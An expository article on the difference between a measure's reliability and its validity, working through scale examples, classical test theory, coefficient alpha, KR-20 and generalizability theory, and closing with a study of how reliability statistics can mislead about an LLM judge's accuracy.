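# Reliability and validity of evaluation metrics: testing a measure's consistency when its accuracy cannot be checked

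## Consistency and correctness as separate questions about a measure

An evaluation metric, or measure, is a procedure that assigns a score, label or number to something to estimate a quantity. Examples include kitchen scales, school examinations, medical diagnoses and the large language models that developers use to grade the answers of other AI systems. The reliability of a measure is how far it gives the same results when repeated under stated conditions. Its validity is how far it captures its target, the quantity its users want to know. Researchers can begin to study reliability by running the procedure twice. To study validity directly, they need ground truth, which means the target's true values, or at least labels that people accept as true, to compare with the scores. In much of medicine, education, forecasting and AI evaluation, ground truth is scarce or absent, so researchers have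 little except the repeated scores to work with.

The error of a single result is the result minus the true value. Part of it is random error, which varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next, and the rest is systematic error, or bias, which recurs in every repetition. JCGM (2012), the joint committee of international bodies that maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the difference between a result and the average that an infinite number of repeat measurements would give. It defines systematic error as the difference between that average and the true value, or an agreed stand-in for it. Repeating the measurement therefore gives a better estimate of the average but does not bring that average closer to the true value.

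### Two scales and one bag

Suppose that a bag of flour weighs exactly 500 g, and that a shopkeeper puts it five times on each of two scales.

| | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings (g) | 530, 531, 529, 530, 530 | 490, 510, 505, 495, 500 |
| Average (g) | 530 | 500 |
| Bias (g) | 30 | 0 |
| Variance (g²) | 0.4 | 50 |
| Mean squared error (g²) | 900.4 | 50 |

The variance is the average squared difference between the readings and their own average. On scale A those differences are 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, and dividing by the five readings gives a variance of 0.4. On scale B the differences are −10, 10, 5, −5 and 0, and their squares add up to 250, so the variance is 50. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the readings and the true weight. Scale A's readings are off by 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 g. The squares of these errors add up to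 4,502, so the mean squared error is 900.4.

A short piece of algebra connects the three quantities. Write *x* for a reading, *m* for the average reading and *t* for the true weight. Then

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*).

Squaring the right-hand side produces the two squares and a cross term, 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*). Over all the readings the cross term averages to zero, because distances from an average always cancel out. What remains is

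mean squared error = bias² + variance.

For scale A that is 30² + 0.4, and for scale B it is 0 + 50. (These variances come from dividing by five, which makes the identity exact for these readings. To estimate the spread of a scale's future readings, statisticians divide by four instead, which gives 0.5 and 62.5.) Taking square roots converts the results back to grams and gives a typical error of about 30 g for scale A and about 7 g for scale B.

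If the shopkeeper doesn't know the true weight, they can still calculate each scale's average and variance, but not its bias or mean squared error. Scale A's readings span 2 g and scale B's span 20 g, so on the readings alone the shopkeeper would prefer scale A, even though its mean squared error is 18 times as large. The shopkeeper can't detect the bias from scale A's five readings, because a 530 g bag on a scale with no bias would produce the same readings as a 500 g bag on a scale that reads 30 g high. The readings depend on the true weight and the bias only through their sum, so taking more readings won't separate the two.

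If the random errors are independent, averaging 50 readings divides the variance by 50. Scale B's average would then have an expected squared error of about 1, while scale A's would still have one of about 900. Extra readings from scale A can even do harm, by making the shopkeeper more confident in the wrong number.

Preferring scale A can still be reasonable because, as JCGM points out, a user can correct for a bias once its size is known. A shopkeeper with a certified 500 g weight can find that scale A reads 30 g high and subtract 30 g from every reading, which reduces the mean squared error to 0.4, far lower than scale B's. A user of scale B can reduce its error only by weighing repeatedly. But correcting scale A requires the certified weight, and it works for a 2 kg bag only if the offset is about the same at that weight. It may not be, since the bias of a method can differ from one level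 of the quantity to another, according to the ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023).

Having two scales helps a little. Their averages differ by 30 g, so, ignoring random error, at least one of them must be off by 15 g or more, but we cannot tell which from the readings.

### The target seen from behind

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the same point in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their book *Noise* (2021). Four teams of friends go to a shooting arcade, and each member fires one shot. One team's shots cluster tightly on the bullseye, and another's cluster just as tightly away from it. A third team's shots scatter widely around the bullseye, and a fourth's scatter widely around some other spot. The reader then sees the targets from the back, where the bullet holes show but the bullseye does not. It is obvious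 which teams' shots are scattered, but nobody can tell which of the two tight clusters is on the bullseye.

Kahneman and his co-authors observe that someone who sees a tight but off-centre cluster from the front of the target can predict that the next shot will land in the same area and can suggest an explanation, perhaps a bent gunsight. Someone behind the target, who cannot see the bullseye, can predict the next shot just as well but cannot tell whether a bent sight or good aim produced the cluster. Being able to predict a measure's next result is therefore no evidence that the result will be correct.

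Many of the judgments that Kahneman and colleagues study have true answers that are "unknown or even unknowable", but they can still check whether the judgments are consistent. They can compare the diagnoses that several physicians give one patient without learning what ails the patient. In one study they cite, software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average. In another, asylum cases were randomly assigned to judges, and one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%. Random assignment should give the judges similar mixes of cases, so the two rates cannot both be right, whatever the right rate may be.

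Scatter is therefore evidence of error even when the true value is unknown. Mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, and a squared bias is never negative, so the mean squared error is at least as large as the variance. Scale B's readings therefore show that its mean squared error is at least 50. Scale A's readings show only that its mean squared error is at least 0.4, which is of no use because the actual figure is more than two thousand times higher.

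### When ground truth is missing

The bullseye can be out of sight for quite different reasons, and some leave more hope than others of ever seeing it.

Often nobody can observe the target. Strictly, this is true even of the bag of flour, because people can learn its weight only by measuring it, and JCGM describes a true value as "in practice, unknowable". Laboratories instead use what ISO calls an accepted reference value, which may be derived from scientific theory, certified by a national or international organisation, or based on a consensus from collaborative experiments. Where none of these exists, ISO permits the mean of a specified population of measurements. Any bias that all those measurements share is also in their mean, so comparing them with the mean cannot reveal it. For example, a shopkeeper who used scale A's own long-run average as the reference value would find no bias in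 scale A.

Physical measurement has reference standards such as certified weights. Psychologists and evaluators of AI systems mostly study constructs, such as intelligence or the quality of an answer, which nobody can observe directly and which have no reference standard. Researchers who score explanations of a neural network's output do not know the true explanation either, and some of them conclude that they can test the reliability of their metrics but not the validity.

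In other cases the truth can be found, but finding it every time is impractical. A biopsy would settle many disputed diagnoses, but no clinic performs one on every patient, and an expert who could check any one of a million graded answers cannot check them all. Evaluators in these cases can usually determine the truth for a small sample, which puts them in a much better position than anyone whose target is a construct.

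An estimate may also be impossible to check because the outcome has not happened yet. When film executives estimate the market for a movie, they can usually compare their estimate with the takings after its release, but not if the studio drops the film. Similarly, once a judge sends an accused person to jail to await trial, nobody will find out whether that person would have fled.

Finally, people may dispute whether there is a fact to be found. Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, traces the argument of *Noise* to an assumption that the world is full of "bullseyes waiting to be hit", in which decision problems have correct answers that fallible humans miss. That assumption is plausible for a diagnosis, but much less so for deciding which of two poems is better or whether a family's troubles justify placing a child in foster care. If there is no correct answer, anyone can still compute the variance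 of people's judgments, but "bias" no longer refers to anything. People can sometimes agree on a value instead. JCGM recognises conventional values, which people assign to a quantity for a given purpose, and its example is the standard acceleration of free fall, 9.80665 m/s². A score that matches a conventional value is correct only by that convention.

### Four vocabularies

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, complained that "a purely verbal confusion" was holding back statistics because statisticians used the same name for the true value they wanted and for their estimate of it. The words for a measure's qualities cause similar trouble. "Reliable" and "consistent" imply a link with the truth in some fields but not in others, so the same word can refer to a measure's correctness or only to its consistency.

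| Field | Word | Meaning | Does checking it require the true value? | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test theory | reliable | repeated scores of the same thing agree | no | high | lower |
| Epistemology | reliable | the process tends to produce true beliefs | yes | low | high |
| Statistics | consistent | the estimate converges on the true value as data accumulate | yes | no | yes |
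| ISO vocabulary | precise | results agree with one another | no | high | lower |
| ISO vocabulary | true | the average of many results is close to the true value | yes | low | high |

Test theory is the branch of psychology concerned with examinations and questionnaires. Its reliability coefficient, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from variance in true scores. The term "true score" is misleading because it means the average that a person or thing would score over endless repetitions, including any bias. The bag's true score on scale A is 530.

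Philosophers of knowledge use "reliable" differently. Alvin Goldman, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it, and defined reliability, as a first approximation, as "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true". By this definition, wishful thinking and guesswork are unreliable, unlike perception, memory and good reasoning. A wishful thinker may well reach the same optimistic conclusion every time, so a process can be highly repeatable but unreliable in Goldman's sense. If the shopkeeper believes after each weighing that the bag's weight is within 10 g of the reading, that belief is false all five times with scale A and true all five times with scale B.

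Reliability in Goldman's sense does not depend on whether anyone can check it. On his theory, a person can hold a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. Critics found this hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, a perfect clairvoyant with no evidence for or against his having this power, who one day finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a process that is always right, but BonJour's intuition is that Norman is not justified in holding it. Users of an accurate measure that nobody has been able to validate are in much the same position.

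In statistics, a consistent estimator is one that converges on the true value as the data grow. Fisher's original criterion was that a statistic, when calculated from the whole population, should equal the quantity it estimates. The average reading of scale B meets this standard if the scale's long-run average is 500 g. The average reading of scale A fails because it converges on 530 g. Fisher used a different word, efficiency, when comparing the scatter of estimators. He compared two formulas for the standard deviation of a normal population, one based on absolute deviations from the mean and one on squared deviations. Both are consistent, but the absolute-deviation formula requires 14% more observations to match the precision of the other. A consistent estimator can also be biased in a finite sample. Dividing the squared deviations by the number of readings, as in the table of the two scales,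 underestimates a scale's variance by a fifth on average with five readings and by 1% with a hundred. The bias shrinks towards zero as the number of readings grows.

The ISO standard gives consistency and correctness separate names. Precision is the closeness of agreement between independent results under stipulated conditions, and it "does not relate to the true value". Trueness is the closeness of the average of many results to the true or accepted reference value. Accuracy covers both. ISO's committee coined "trueness" partly because doctors and lawyers objected to the older word "bias", and partly because many people took "accuracy" to include random error as well as systematic error. JCGM still warns readers against writing "precision" when they mean accuracy. The definitions are also changing. In the draft fourth edition of JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (ISO,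 2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, error, accuracy and trueness all refer to reference values, with true values as a special case.

That change suits a laboratory that has a reference value. Someone who has only the repeated scores can estimate precision as ISO defines it and reliability as test theorists define it, but none of the other properties in the table. This leaves open what consistency alone can show about a measure.

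## Estimating reliability from repeated scores without the true value

In the early 1900s the psychologist Charles Spearman found that two measurements of the same mental ability in the same people did not correlate perfectly. He reasoned that random error must be weakening every correlation he computed, and that to correct for it he needed to know how much of the variation in his scores was error. He had no true values to compare the scores with, but his 1904 solution requires only two scores for each person. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* treats this solution as the start of classical test theory.

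The theory writes an observed score as

*X* = *T* + *E*,

where *T* is the true score, the person's average over endless repetitions, and *E* is the error. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968) is the standard treatment, require the repetitions to be independent. The error is the rest of the observed score, so each person's errors average zero by definition. It follows that errors do not correlate with true scores across a population, and that the variances add up:

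Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*E*).

The reliability coefficient is Var(*T*)/Var(*X*). With one score per person, a researcher knows Var(*X*) but cannot tell how it divides into its two parts.

### Two forms of one test

Suppose eight pupils take two forms of a spelling test that use different words. Their teacher sees only the last two columns of this table.

| Pupil | True score | Form A | Form B |
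|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| 3 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| 6 | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| 7 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| 8 | 60 | 65 | 65 |

Every true score lies 10 points from the mean of 50, so the true-score variance is 100. Every error is 5 points up or down, so the error variance is 25, and the reliability is 100/125 = 0.80. The teacher can get the same figure without the true scores. Each form has a variance of 125. The covariance of the two forms, the average product of each pupil's distances from the two means, is 100. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.80.

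To see why this works, write the two scores as *X*₁ = *T*₁ + *E*₁ and *X*₂ = *T*₂ + *E*₂. Their covariance has four parts:

Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) = Cov(*T*₁, *T*₂) + Cov(*T*₁, *E*₂) + Cov(*E*₁, *T*₂) + Cov(*E*₁, *E*₂).

The two middle terms are zero, because each person's errors average zero whatever their true score. Now assume that everyone has the same true score on both forms. The first term is then the covariance of *T* with itself, which is Var(*T*). Assume next that the errors on one form are uncorrelated with the errors on the other, and the last term disappears. What remains is

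Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) = Var(*T*).

A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If the two forms also have equal error variances, their standard deviations are equal and that product is simply Var(*X*). So

correlation of *X*₁ and *X*₂ = Var(*T*)/Var(*X*).

Psychometricians call forms that meet these conditions parallel. The correlation between parallel forms is already the share of observed variance that true scores account for, so it does not need to be squared. Chen and Krauss (2004) point out in *Reliability* that a correlation of 0.80 between parallel tests means that true scores account for 80% of the observed variance, not 64%. Squaring gives the share of variance when applied to the correlation between observed and true scores, which in this example is √0.80, or about 0.89.

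### When an assumption fails

Unequal true scores don't always bias the reliability estimate. If form B is harder and lowers every pupil's score by 10 points, the correlation between the forms stays the same. But the correlation underestimates reliability when the forms measure partly different things and would rank people differently even without error. For example, if the true scores on two forms correlate at 0.9 and each form has a reliability of 0.80, the observed scores correlate at only 0.72.

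When the error variances differ, the correlation falls between the two reliabilities. With a true-score variance of 80 and error variances of 20 and 80, the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.50 and the correlation is 0.63. The covariance is still 80, so dividing it by each form's own variance gives both reliabilities, provided that the true scores are equal. *Reliability* (Revelle and Condon, 2014) shows that with four or more forms, researchers can estimate each form's reliability without assuming equal true scores, as long as all the forms measure one construct and their errors remain uncorrelated.

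Correlated errors usually raise the coefficient. Spearman's example was a person who is ill during both tests. Suppose the true-score variance is 80, the error variance is 20, and the errors on the two forms have a covariance of 10. The forms then correlate at (80 + 10)/100 = 0.90, although the reliability is 0.80. If the pupils made identical errors both times, the correlation would be 1. The teacher could not detect the inflation from the two columns of scores, because a true-score variance of 90 with an uncorrelated error variance of 10 would produce the same variances and covariance.

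William Brown, a contemporary critic of Spearman, tried to test whether measurement errors were random. He measured two abilities twice each and argued that, if errors were random, the first measurements of the two abilities should covary as much as the second measurements did. Traub records that Brown's data failed this test. Passing it would have proved little, because the test could not detect errors that the two abilities shared equally on both occasions. Spearman replied that an investigator who finds correlated errors should design a better experiment. Truman Kelley, another founder of classical test theory, wrote in 1942 that a reliability coefficient contains "a belief or point of view of the investigator", namely that the two scores are comparable.

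### Where the second score comes from

Researchers rarely have two perfectly parallel forms, so they approximate them in several ways. The choice determines which fluctuations count as error.

| Method | What researchers compute | What lowers the coefficient | What they count as true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | correlation between two sittings of the same test | changes between the occasions | quirks of the particular items, remembered answers |
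| Parallel forms on one day | correlation between the forms | differences between the two sets of items | the person's state that day |
| Parallel forms months apart | correlation between the forms | both kinds of difference | whatever persists across forms and months |
| Split halves | correlation between the halves, adjusted for length | differences between the halves | the person's state that day |
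| Alpha and KR-20 | a formula based on item variances | differences among the items | the person's state that day |

Test-retest is the simplest method, but its two scores are often not independent. People remember their earlier answers and repeat their earlier mistakes, which inflates the coefficient. Revelle and Condon (2018), in *Reliability from α to ω*, cite a study in which people who saw the same questions twice in one session took about 80% as long the second time. A longer wait weakens memory but gives people time to change. If they change by different amounts, the coefficient falls even when the test is just as precise. For example, a low retest correlation for a measure of mood may only mean that people's moods changed. A researcher needs at least three sittings to separate lasting traits from passing states.

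The correlation also measures only whether people keep their positions relative to one another. A group of Scots took an ability test at age 11 and again at about 80, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.66. They did better as adults than as children, but a correlation doesn't change when everyone's score rises by the same amount.

Parallel forms use different items, so a person's odd reading of one question no longer counts as true score. Someone who answers "I enjoy a lively party" with an unusual idea of "lively" will probably do so again at a retest, but a second form doesn't have to contain that item. Such forms are hard to write because they should match in difficulty without being so alike that people carry answers from one to the other.

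A cheaper approach is to split a single test into halves, such as the odd and even items, and correlate the two half-scores. This gives the reliability of a test half as long, so it needs an adjustment. Spearman and Brown published the formula in adjacent articles in 1910. When a test doubles in length and the new items are parallel to the old ones, every true score doubles, so the true-score variance quadruples. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error variance only doubles. Variances of 80 and 20 become 320 and 40, and the reliability rises from 0.80 to 320/360, or 0.89. In general, if a test has reliability *r*, a test *n* times as long has reliability

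*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For two halves that correlate at *r*, the whole test therefore has an estimated reliability of 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

Enough weakly correlated items can make a reliable test by this formula. Revelle and Condon calculate that a coefficient of 0.90 takes 14 items with an average correlation of 0.4, or 36 items with an average correlation of 0.2. They also warn that asking the same question many times could produce a very high coefficient, but that such consistency would be meaningless.

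The result of a split depends on the split. A 16-item test divides into two halves of eight in 6,435 ways, and when Revelle and Condon tried them all on one ability test, the estimates ran from 0.73 to 0.87, with an average of 0.83. Researchers now mostly avoid the choice by using coefficient alpha. For a test of *k* items,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ Var(*X*ᵢ)/Var(*X*)),

where Var(*X*ᵢ) is the variance of scores on item *i* and Var(*X*) is the variance of the total. The variance of a total is the sum of the item variances plus the covariance of every item with every other item. If the items' errors are uncorrelated, those covariances come from true scores alone. Let *c* be the average covariance, and use it as an estimate of each item's own true-score variance. The true-score variance of the total is then *k*²*c*, and dividing that by Var(*X*) gives alpha.

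Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson had already published the version for items marked right or wrong in 1937. It was the twentieth formula in their article, hence the name KR-20, and evaluators have since applied it to an LLM judge. If a share *p* of people get an item right, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

KR-20 = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/Var(*X*)).

If half the pupils answer each of ten questions correctly, each question has a variance of 0.25, and the ten variances sum to 2.5. If the total scores have a variance of 10, KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/10), or 0.83. If success on one question were unrelated to success on any other, the total scores would have a variance of only 2.5 and KR-20 would be zero.

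*Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* (Cronbach, 1951) showed that alpha is the mean of all split-half coefficients, provided that the halves have the same number of items and the split-half formula allows their variances to differ. According to Cortina (1993), if the Spearman-Brown adjustment is used instead, this holds only if the items have equal standard deviations.

Alpha equals the reliability when each person's true scores on any two items differ by a constant that is the same for everyone. Otherwise alpha is lower than the reliability, sometimes far lower. In *Part II*, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) give the example of adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three hardly correlate, so alpha is near 0. But the reliability is near 1, because repeated measurements would give each person nearly the same total. As *Rejoinder*, a later paper in the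 same debate, explains, an alpha of 0.9 therefore means that the reliability is between 0.9 and 1.

Critics object that alpha can exceed the reliability when errors on different items are correlated, as when a headache spoils a pupil's whole paper. Sijtsma and Pfadt answer that correlated errors contradict the assumptions of the theorem that alpha is a lower bound on reliability. In Lord and Novick's theory, a true score belongs to a person, a test and the conditions of administration, so a headache that lasts the whole sitting can count as part of that day's true score. This defends the theorem but does little to help a teacher who wants to know how the pupil would do next week. Cronbach (1978), in *Citation Classics*, described alpha as the consistency of persons over items with the occasion held fixed.

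### The error in one person's score

A coefficient of 0.80 does not tell a pupil how far their own score might be off. Since the error variance is the unreliable share of the observed variance, its square root is

standard error of measurement = SD(*X*) × √(1 − reliability).

With a reliability of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √0.20, or about 4.5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of scores fall within 9 points of the person's true score. The difference between two people's scores contains both of their errors, so its standard error is larger, about 6.3 points, and an admissions officer should hesitate to rank two applicants who are 5 points apart. The standard error of measurement is an average over the people tested. Chen and Krauss note that errors tend to be smaller for people with extreme scores than for those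 in the middle.

Extreme scores also tend to contain errors that push them away from the mean. The best estimate of a true score is therefore the group mean plus the reliability times the difference between the person's score and that mean. With a mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.5, a trainee pilot who scores 70 has an estimated true score of 60, and one who scores 30 has an estimate of 40. On the next flight the first will probably do worse and the second better, whatever their instructor says. Instructors who praise good flights and criticise bad ones may therefore conclude that praise makes pilots worse and criticism makes them better.

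The reliability coefficient can change from one group to another even when the standard error stays the same. Suppose a test's error variance is 20. In a school where the true-score variance is 80, the reliability is 80/100 = 0.80. In a selective class where the true-score variance is only 20, it is 20/40 = 0.50. The standard error is √20, about 4.5 points, in both. The test is equally precise in the two groups, but pupils in the selective class are harder to tell apart because their true scores are closer together.

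In the shopkeeper's example, Scale B's readings have an estimated variance of 62.5 g². Its reliability is 0.99 for assorted bags whose true scores have a standard deviation of 100 g, but 0.29 for factory-filled bags whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 g. A reliability coefficient therefore depends on the population as well as the measure, so two measures' coefficients are comparable only if both come from similar groups. Researchers sometimes adjust for a narrowed group. In the Scottish study, the less able children were less likely to return at age 80, and correcting for their absence raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.73.

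### The true score and the true value

A bias that is the same for everyone is as hard to detect here as scale A's bias was. If the marker of the spelling test gave all eight pupils 10 points too many on both forms, the correlation, alpha and the standard error would not change.

A recurring error that differs from person to person is worse, because it can raise the coefficient. Suppose the marker consistently takes points off for untidy handwriting. If the pupils' spelling ability has a variance of 60, the handwriting penalty an independent variance of 20 and random error a variance of 20, the reliability is (60 + 20)/100 = 0.80, but spelling ability accounts for only 60% of the variance in scores. A marker who ignored handwriting would lower the reliability to 60/80 = 0.75, but the scores would measure spelling better. Reliability limits how strongly scores can correlate with what they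 are meant to measure, but a change that raises reliability can still make the scores a worse measure of it.

Borsboom (2009), in *True scores*, argues that test theory does not justify describing the true score as a person's real standing on the construct, as many textbooks do. He points out that Lord and Novick changed the theory of errors when they borrowed it from astronomy. Astronomers who measured a planet's position many times took the mean as an estimate of where the planet was, on the assumption that their errors would cancel, which could be false. Lord and Novick defined the true score as the average score, so the errors average zero by definition and no data could show otherwise.

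People remember, learn and tire when they answer the same question repeatedly, so Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment in which a person is brainwashed after each answer to remove all trace of it. Borsboom objects that this doesn't specify what varies between repetitions. If nothing varies, the source of the error is unexplained. If everything varies, influences that researchers normally regard as systematic become random error. If only the "unsystematic" influences vary, the researcher has decided in advance what to call error.

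Every procedure has a true score, even if that score corresponds to nothing anyone wants to know. Borsboom invents a test that asks people whether they would like to be military leaders, gives them a small sum to solve, asks whether they are over six feet tall, and multiplies the result by the number of letters in their name. He expects the test to be highly reliable because scores would differ far more between people than between one person's repeated attempts.

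His other example has a definite true value. Suppose that a patient either has Alzheimer's disease (1) or does not (0), and that a diagnostic test makes only random mistakes. It detects the disease in 80% of the patients who have it and clears 70% of those who do not. A patient with the disease then has a true score of 0.80, and a patient without it has a true score of 0.30. Neither score can equal the patient's true value as long as the test sometimes misclassifies such patients. Redefining error as the test result minus the true value does not make the textbook reading correct. That error would average −0.20 for patients with the disease and +0.30 for those without it, so it would correlate with the true value, but the theory requires a correlation of zero.

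Borsboom concludes that a true score has meaning only in relation to the test that defines it. This matters for the derivation from parallel forms, which first assumed that two different tests have the same true scores. Two tests may happen to yield equal averages, but the claim that they do so because they measure the same thing is a separate hypothesis, which the theory cannot express. Borsboom accepts that the true score would equal the true value for a valid measure of a stable, continuous quantity, with many small independent disturbances. An unbiased kitchen scale comes close to meeting these conditions, but he says no psychological test meets them.

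This objection concerns an interpretation and does not affect the arithmetic. Borsboom later co-wrote a defence of classical test theory, *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024). In it, they praise the theory as a general theory of noise that makes very few assumptions and does not require a test's items to measure the same attribute. That generality is also why the theory applies equally well to the test that uses the letters of people's names. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom argue that the value of total scores ultimately depends on how well they predict events and behaviour that matter in practice. Those predictions cannot be checked with repeated scores alone.

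## Conditions that are varied and conditions that are held fixed

Test-retest, parallel forms and alpha each produce a single error variance, so a teacher who wants to know whether an essay mark depends more on the topic, the marker or the day would need several studies. In the 1960s Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam developed generalizability theory, which estimates these sources of error together. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), a single generalizability analysis can estimate the errors behind all three classical kinds of reliability.

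A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the topic, the marker or the day. Investigators decide which topics and markers they would accept, and they call this set a universe. A person's universe score is the average they would get over every condition in it. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, describe generalizability theory as concerned with how well investigators can infer that score from their observations. The universe score replaces the true score of classical theory, but it depends on which universe the investigators choose, so one pupil can have several. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, notes, for example, that the designer of a writing test cannot sensibly choose essay prompts and raters without some idea of who will take it.

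### One wording or any wording

Suppose developers test many AI systems on the same tasks. They use several wordings of the instructions and run every system more than once with each wording. A system's score is then the overall average plus four effects, and the variance of each effect is a variance component.

| Component | Variance | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 4 | some systems do better than others on average over all wordings |
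| Wordings | 1 | some wordings raise or lower every system's score |
| System by wording | 2 | some wordings suit particular systems |
| Runs | 1 | a system's score changes although nothing else has |

The developers can find these figures from variances and covariances, as the teacher did with two forms of a spelling test. In a single run under one wording, the variance across systems is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The wording component is absent because the wording shifts every system equally. Two runs under the same wording differ only in noise, so their covariance is 6. Two runs under different wordings share only the system effect, so their covariance is 4. The variance from run noise is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, and the variance from the system-by-wording interaction is 6 − 4 = 2. The wording component is the variance of the wordings' average scores, provided that there are enough systems for the other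 effects to average out. With only one run per wording, the developers could not separate the interaction from the noise in the remaining variance of 3.

Suppose they choose one wording and run the test twice. The two sets of scores would correlate at 6/7, or 0.86. Another company, which words the instructions differently, wants to know whether it would rank the systems in the same order. Only the system component carries over to a new wording, so the correlation between the two companies' scores would be 4/7, or 0.57. This is the relative coefficient, often called the generalizability coefficient, and its error consists of the interaction and the noise.

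A regulator might instead require every system to score at least 70. A system could then pass with an easy wording and fail with a harsh one, even if the ranking stayed the same, so the wording component also counts as error. The absolute coefficient, also called the index of dependability, is 4/8 = 0.50.

The coefficients 0.86, 0.57 and 0.50 come from the same systems and the same scores, but each measures a different kind of consistency. In the rerun, a system that suits the chosen wording benefits both times, so the interaction variance of 2 counts as true score. Psychometricians call a condition that never changes during a study a hidden facet. Error from a hidden facet is counted as true score, which raises the coefficient. As with correlated errors on the two spelling forms, the developers cannot detect this from the reruns alone.

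Holding a facet fixed is legitimate if its condition will never change. For example, developers who will always use the same wording can report 0.86 and state the wording. A facet is random if its conditions are a sample from a larger set. Huebner et al. note in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* that guides for practitioners have paid less attention to the choice between fixed and random facets.

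### Planning the second study from the first

Generalizability theorists call the study that estimates the components a G study. They then use its results to plan a D study, or decision study, which produces the scores that people will act on. Averaging over several wordings divides the wording and interaction components by the number of wordings, and it divides the noise by the total number of runs. For *w* wordings with *r* runs each,

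relative coefficient = 4 / (4 + 2/*w* + 1/(*wr*)).

The absolute coefficient has an extra 1/*w* in the denominator. Ten runs of each system can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| Design | Same wordings again | Other wordings, ranking | Other wordings, absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| One wording, ten runs | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

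Developers who only repeated the test under the same conditions would find a reliability of 0.98 for both ten-run designs and might choose the simpler one. But with a single wording, more runs cannot raise the relative coefficient above 4/6, or 0.67. Reaching 0.90 takes seven wordings for rankings and nine for absolute scores.

Similar arithmetic helps investigators choose between adding tasks and adding raters. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example in which two raters score each person on three tasks. The variance between people is 0.25, the relative error variance is 0.09 and the absolute error variance is 0.12, so the relative coefficient is 0.74 and the absolute coefficient is 0.68. Of the relative error, 0.05 arises because different people do better on different tasks, 0.02 because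 different raters favour different people, and 0.02 from everything else. Doubling either the tasks or the raters would produce twelve ratings per person. Doubling the tasks would reduce the relative error to 0.055 and raise the relative coefficient to 0.82, while doubling the raters would raise the coefficient only to 0.78.

### A judge with no variance of its own

The hidden facet in the wording example was the prompt. When one language model does all the grading, the grader is also a hidden facet. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested what reliability statistics can reveal about such a grader.

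Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions and wrote a checklist of ten statements for each question. Each answer contained a random selection of the statements, and a misleading sentence on the same subtopic often replaced a missing one. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict for every statement. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used a single prompt to judge which statements each answer contained. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. KR-20, the internal-consistency coefficient for items marked right or wrong, was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. Because a perfect judge would have produced nearly the same coefficient, 0.52 cannot be taken as the judge's reliability.

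The match is partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, at the same rates, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. Its actual errors clustered in particular answers, which increased the differences between answers and raised the coefficient again. The usable answers also came from only 13 questions, so the difference between the coefficients is uncertain by about 0.07 either way.

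Zhu's simulations vary the answers while keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when all answers were equally likely to contain any statement, and 0.68 when that likelihood ranged from 10% for the poorest answers to 90% for the best. A narrow spread of ability lowers a test's reliability in a selective class in the same way. A wider spread can also hide a higher error rate. In simulations with different judges, KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate and 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set of answers.

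The cause is the study's design. KR-20 divides the variance in verdicts among the answers, the checklist statements and a remainder. If the judge is generous to certain answers, that adds to the variance between answers. If it misreads one statement every time, that adds to the variance between statements. Its other mistakes go into the remainder. Because the judge and the prompt stay the same throughout, none of these parts isolates the judge's effect. Any other statistic computed from the same verdicts can only recombine the same parts.

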